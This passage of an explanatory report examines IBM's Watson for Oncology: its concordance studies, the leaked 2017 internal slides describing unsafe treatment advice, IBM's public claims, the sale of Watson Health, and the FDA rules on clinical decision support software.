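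Of the 107 unmatched patients, 55 received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination the software did not offer. Tian and colleagues consider it as safe and effective as the alternatives and want IBM to add it. If they are right, this treatment cannot explain shorter survival in these patients, and the matched and unmatched groups probably differed in some other way. Wu and colleagues found two colorectal studies with similar survival results and warned of the same kind of confounding in one of them.

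*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the software's advice changed doctors' minds. Doctors at Hackensack University Medical Center in New Jersey chose treatments for 88 breast cancer cases, then chose again after seeing the advice and data on how similar patients had been treated. Three breast cancer specialists initially chose a treatment that the software accepted in 87.9% of their answers, and they hardly changed their answers afterward. Among ten cancer doctors who specialized in other diseases, the share rose from 75.5% to 95.3%.

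So less experienced doctors follow the software, as IBM hoped they would in places like Mongolia. But McNamara and colleagues scored the answers against the software's own categories, so doctors who followed bad advice would also have scored better. The specialists' independent agreement is some evidence that most of the advice was reasonable, at least for postmenopausal women with breast cancer in New Jersey. One of the three specialists had worked at MSK, and she agreed with the software most often.

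### The pooled results

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients. Watson rated the doctors' choice "recommended" in 52.74% of cases. It rated the choice either "recommended" or "for consideration" in 81.52%, but this figure covers only eight studies and 1,807 patients, because Zhou, Zeng and Li lacked the necessary breakdown for the South Korean study of 656 patients. Including that study's 65.8% lowers the figure to about 77%.

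Manipal supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients. The breast cancer totals are too high to have come from the hospital's original agreement rate of 73%. Using 73% instead of the later 93% lowers the overall result again, to about 72%.

An average may not mean much here because the results vary so widely. Wu and colleagues give a range of 23.2% to 95.83% across their 26 studies. The lowest figure comes from 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea and the highest from 24 ovarian cancer patients in China, where one more disagreement would have lowered the figure by about four percentage points. Their table also lists 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, so the range is wider than they state. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, for advanced disease (though not in lung cancer) and where patients could not get the recommended drugs.

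Most, but not all, of these reasons concern local circumstances. In the largest study, of 1,977 Chinese women with breast cancer, agreement was 56%, and the doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson's advice being inconsistent with the NCCN guidelines, rather than to Chinese medicine or insurance.

### Who did the studies, and what they were good for

In 2017, STAT found that every study but one involved a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. The pattern continued in later journal articles. The Manipal breast cancer paper had 11 authors, of whom six worked at the hospital and four were current or retired IBM employees, including Norden, who also co-wrote the Hackensack study.

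A hospital's being a customer doesn't make its figures false. Gil was also a customer, and its doctors published first-choice agreement below 50%. Unpublished results are the greater danger. Rigshospitalet got a poor result, did not become a customer and never published it.

There is a reasonable case for starting with studies of agreement, which are cheap, put no patient at risk and can expose gross failures before anyone acts on the software's advice. Coiera called such measures a technical checkpoint on the way to a major clinical trial. Suwanvecho and colleagues described even their blinded comparison as a first step. They wanted later studies to compare doctors' decisions with and without the software, and then to follow patients' long-term health.

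IBM sold the product without taking those later steps. The rules did not require a trial, and Norden saw no need for one. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked STAT. The comparison is poor because a paratrooper without a parachute would almost certainly die, whereas most of these patients already had a cancer specialist, and at Bumrungrad the specialists did better than the software. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on AI in health care, suggested that IBM had a commercial reason not to run a trial. Hospitals were already buying the product, so a good result would have gained IBM little, and a marginal one would have been "really bad news".

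## The leaked IBM slides, the replies and the sale of Watson Health, 2017 to 2026

On June 26, 2017, Andrew Norden of IBM warned managers at Watson Health that a rigorous study of Watson for Oncology would be "a very high-risk endeavor" while IBM was selling the product around the world. He said the result might embarrass the company at best and seriously damage the business at worst.

Norden was an oncologist and the division's deputy chief health officer. His June presentation and another on July 27 circulated widely among Watson Health's managers. He left IBM that August. A year later STAT published its story after seeing only portions of both presentations, so some of the quotations lack context. Norden declined to discuss them.

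### What Norden told the managers

According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden called the advice "often inaccurate" and questioned the underlying technology and how the team had built the content. He wrote that MSK's recommendations departed from the NCCN guidelines and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Such departures can be good medicine, but doctors at other hospitals could not easily tell which ones were.

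A doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital, told IBM that the product was "a piece of s—". The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, but could not use it for most cases. Hernandez and Greenwald (2018) reported in *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Jupiter had been using the software on patients only since March 2017. K. Adam Lee, who headed thoracic surgery there, described Watson to them as an additional voice on a committee that reviewed 10 to 15 cases a week. But he also said that it rarely affected treatment, because the doctors generally agreed with it, and that it had helped to attract patients.

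Some of IBM's developers and oncologists had "confided" in Norden that the product was "very limited". He wrote that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". It is unclear which studies he had in mind, but Manipal's second review fits that description because it reopened only the cases where the doctors' recommendations differed from the software's.

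Norden expected sophisticated buyers to ask for prospective studies, which follow patients from the moment a hospital starts using the software. These buyers would want to know whether it made doctors keep to guidelines, saved money or raised scores for quality of care. He thought the current system was unlikely to do any of these, so his warning about a rigorous study meant that he expected the product to do badly in one.

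Norden suggested two ways to fix the software. IBM could train it on more cases that reflected how MSK really treated patients, with statisticians setting the minimum number. Or IBM could base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country, and let MSK note where its own doctors did something different. The second option would have addressed many of the complaints from Asia and Europe, but it would also have made the product much more like the guidelines hospitals already had.

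Norden also hoped for help from Cota, a company that compares a patient with a private database of how doctors treated other patients. IBM and Cota had been developing a joint product since June 2017, and Norden moved to Cota in August, which is a reason to be a little wary of his enthusiasm for its data. There is less reason to doubt the complaints, since they came from customers and colleagues, and doctors in Copenhagen and South Korea had raised similar ones.

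MSK made its own deal with Cota in November 2017 to have its historical patient records analyzed, and received equity in the company. Caitlin Hool, a spokeswoman for the hospital, told STAT that the insights in such records were often out of reach because the data were "unstructured" and "disjointed". MSK had defended invented training cases by saying that old records go out of date. Hool's answer suggests that MSK likely also used invented cases because the real records were hard to use.

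### The patient with severe bleeding

STAT described one of the bad recommendations, which was for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The software recommended combination chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin).

Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumors use to grow new blood vessels. Normal vessels need the same signal to stay healthy, so the drug can cause bleeding, a concern with lung tumors, which may lie close to large vessels. Its label carried a "black box" warning, the most serious kind in the United States, that it could lead to "severe or fatal hemorrhage" and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

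Doctors use chemotherapy with bevacizumab for some lung cancers, so the advice might have been reasonable for a similar man who was not bleeding. But the software was supposed to color a treatment red if the patient had a condition that ruled it out. Perhaps the system had no way to record the bleeding, or its training cases did not show that bleeding was a reason to avoid this treatment. Eric Topol, who directed the Scripps Translational Science Institute, said "Oy vey" when he heard about the case, and added that such algorithms were meant to improve safety.

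MSK replied that it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it, which may well be right. It added that the case showed why testing matters and why the treating doctor's judgment has to come first. Finding such an error in a test is better than finding it in a clinic, but it is less reassuring when the product is already on sale, and MSK did not say whether hospitals were using the version being tested. There is also no way to estimate how common such errors were, because only one of the multiple examples Norden wrote of is public.

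### Whether anyone was harmed

STAT reported that the documents contained "no mention that patients were actually harmed". Other outlets turned this into stronger claims. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that "no patients were harmed". Healthcare Dive wrote that no patients had died as a result of the advice and attributed this to STAT, which had not reported it.

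Norden was reviewing a product for its managers, and nothing in the published portions suggests that he had traced what happened to patients. To find harm or rule it out, someone would have had to identify the patients whose treatment changed because of the software and check how they fared.

Watson probably did change some patients' treatment. John Kelly, the IBM senior vice president in charge of Watson, told Hernandez and Greenwald that its recommendations had changed the course of care in 2% to 10% of cases. Out of 84,000 patients, that would be roughly 1,680 to 8,400 people, but the total includes users of IBM's genomics software, so the number for Watson for Oncology must be lower. Hernandez and Greenwald wrote that no published research showed Watson improving outcomes, and without such research it is also unclear whether the changes harmed patients.

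Doctors provided most of the protection. An oncologist who knows the warning on bevacizumab would ignore the advice, and at Jupiter the software seldom changed anything. Patients treated by generalists in Mongolia had much less protection.

### IBM's replies and its earlier praise

In the statement Morris quoted, IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation". The slides were a year old, so the objection about timeliness was fair. IBM said that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year and added national guidelines for cancers "ranging from colon to liver cancer". In the statements that Morris and STAT quoted, IBM did not dispute that the slides were genuine.

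The new guidelines seem to partly implement one of Norden's proposed repairs, although STAT could not establish whether IBM had acted on his suggestions. Adding guidelines to a product also doesn't mean that it ranks treatments by them. The blinded comparison at Bumrungrad may have used one of the newer releases, and the hospital's panel still rejected about a quarter of the software's advice.

Vincent The, head of strategy at a Dutch company that was helping IBM bring the software to hospitals in the Netherlands, said in June 2018 that Watson seemed to be "maturing quite a bit" but was not yet good enough. His company wanted the software to challenge its thinking and had no interest in whether Watson agreed with doctors or guidelines.

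IBM's executives had been far more positive in public. In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, Watson Health head Deborah DiSanzo told STAT that physicians would "revolt" if she took the product away. IBM chief executive Ginni Rometty predicted on CNBC that month that Watson would handle diagnosis and treatment for most of "what causes 80% of the cancer in the world". In April 2018 Kelly said that Watson for Oncology was "going fabulously".

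It is less clear how much each of them knew. The slides circulated in DiSanzo's division, so she had probably seen them by the end of that summer, but she may have given her interview before June 26. Kelly and Rometty ranked above the division, and no published evidence shows that either of them received the slides. Kelly's remark is the hardest to excuse, because he ran the whole Watson business and made the remark nine months after the second presentation. In September 2017, Rometty said that a company must be transparent about the data it used to train its systems. IBM was then still describing the invented patients used to train Watson for Oncology as historical cases.

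After the story came out, DiSanzo wrote a blog post warning that people who read only "certain media reports" would get "an incomplete and inaccurate perspective", according to WRAL TechWire. In August, Kelly attacked the Wall Street Journal. Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) printed much of his response. Kelly asked whether Watson could help oncologists make better decisions and answered with "a resounding 'yes'", citing peer-reviewed research and feedback from users.

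Both examples printed there concern Watson for Genomics, a different product that matched mutations in a tumor to drugs. One example was that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had extended its contract. But the department's oncologist on that project had just told Hernandez and Greenwald that Watson's recommendations could be wrong even for well-established treatments. He also said it was fast and good at finding useful papers.

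MSK's doctors were more candid than IBM. Mark Kris, who coordinated the training, admitted to Hernandez and Greenwald that the software was neither as nuanced as he would like nor fully up to date. "But for what it is, it's pretty darned good," he said. MSK did not use it for its own patients, though this counts less against the tool because the hospital had built it for doctors who lacked MSK's expertise. Still, Hool said the tool was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK", which was far more modest than the sales pitch.

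### From layoffs to a sale

Watson Health was already shrinking when the slides came out, so the leak cannot have started its decline. In June 2018 the division decided to scale back its business selling hospitals tools for managing performance-based contracts, and blamed weak demand and changes to the Affordable Care Act. Healthcare Dive reported that IBM also confirmed layoffs at Watson Health but did not say how many people it had laid off.

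By August, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to Hernandez and Greenwald. Manipal had at first used the software for every cancer patient but now used it only for difficult cases, about 30% of the total. The advice influenced care in 9% of those cases, or roughly 3% of all its cancer patients. IBM countered that the number of Manipal patients using Watson had held steady since January 2017, and Kelly said that revenue from the cancer products was doubling every year but did not disclose the amount.

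IBM had also spent almost $5 billion since 2015 on companies that held medical records, insurance claims and other health data. It planned to combine the data to make its products smarter. A former employee and a hospital executive said IBM never did, partly because it had underestimated the work. Kelly said the work was still going on.

DiSanzo left her post in October 2018 after three years and joined a strategy team elsewhere in IBM, as Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson Health chief Deborah DiSanzo steps down from post* reported. Kelly took over Watson Health, which IBM still called "this successful business" in a statement quoted by Fortune's *Brainstorm Health Daily* (2018). In April 2019 IBM stopped selling Watson for Drug Discovery to new customers, which SiliconANGLE's *IBM stops new sales of its AI-based Watson Health Drug Discovery platform* attributed to sluggish sales.

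IBM ended Watson for Oncology so quietly that the date is uncertain. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), a New York Times article, reported that IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and had "also shelved" Watson for Oncology. IBM may have withdrawn Watson for Oncology at the same time, and certainly did so before July 2021. In the same article, Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled urging the company to begin with something narrow, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, and being told that he "didn't understand."

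On January 21, 2022, IBM and the private equity firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that Francisco Partners would buy health data and analytics assets from Watson Health. They did not disclose the price, but Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, wrote that it was reportedly more than $1 billion and that IBM was keeping the core Watson technology. The named products included insurance and hospital data, a drug reference called Micromedex and imaging software, but not Watson for Oncology.

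The sale closed on June 30, 2022, and Francisco Partners set up the business as a new company, Merative, in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Merative describes itself as the former IBM Watson Health. At launch it had six product families, none of which was a cancer treatment adviser.

### Why nobody had to run a trial

Drug companies must test a new cancer drug in patients before they can sell it. American law asks much less of software that advises the doctor who chooses the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. But in the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, Congress took certain decision support software out of that category, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

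1. It does not acquire or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

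The Act can only be part of the explanation. IBM had been selling Watson for Oncology for about two years when Congress passed the Act, and most customers were in countries where it did not apply. Regulating Watson as a device would not have guaranteed a trial either, since the FDA lets some devices onto the market after a notification and exempts others from review.

Companies also waited a long time to learn how FDA interpreted the four criteria. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency proposed its first guidance on December 8, 2017, several months after Norden's presentations, and revised the draft in September 2019. FDA issued the final version in 2022, after IBM had shelved the product.

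Under the 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it was for urgent decisions. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

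FDA loosened its reading on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version with another on January 29. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other requirements. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) also see signs that FDA expects less detailed disclosure under the fourth criterion. They welcomed some of the changes, but noted that FDA had not asked for public comment and wondered whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety.

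Watson for Oncology would probably pass most of this test today. It used patient information that a clinician had checked, not raw scans, and gave its advice to doctors. FDA accepts a "prioritized list" of treatment options under the third criterion, which describes Watson's green, orange and red list well. The second criterion is less certain, because FDA wants medical information that somebody has independently verified, and MSK's training cases contained its doctors' opinions.

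The product looks weakest on the fourth criterion. Its treatment rankings came from the judgment of a few doctors in New York, not from the studies attached to each treatment. IBM could have said that doctors were free to read those studies, but the Korean surgeon puzzled by the taxane advice could read the attached paper and still not learn the basis for the recommendation.

The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how the software arrives at its advice, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. These recommendations are not binding, and a company may satisfy the statute in other ways. IBM's claim about "thousands of historical cases" would not have met the recommendation on data, because a doctor who believed it would have misunderstood where the advice came from.

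IBM could have corrected that without a trial. The FDA lists an "expert panel" among the acceptable ways to produce recommendations, so IBM might only have needed to tell doctors how few specialists and invented patients the recommendations were based on, and to report the concordance studies as its validation. Doctors would then have known how much weight to give the advice, though not whether patients did better with it.
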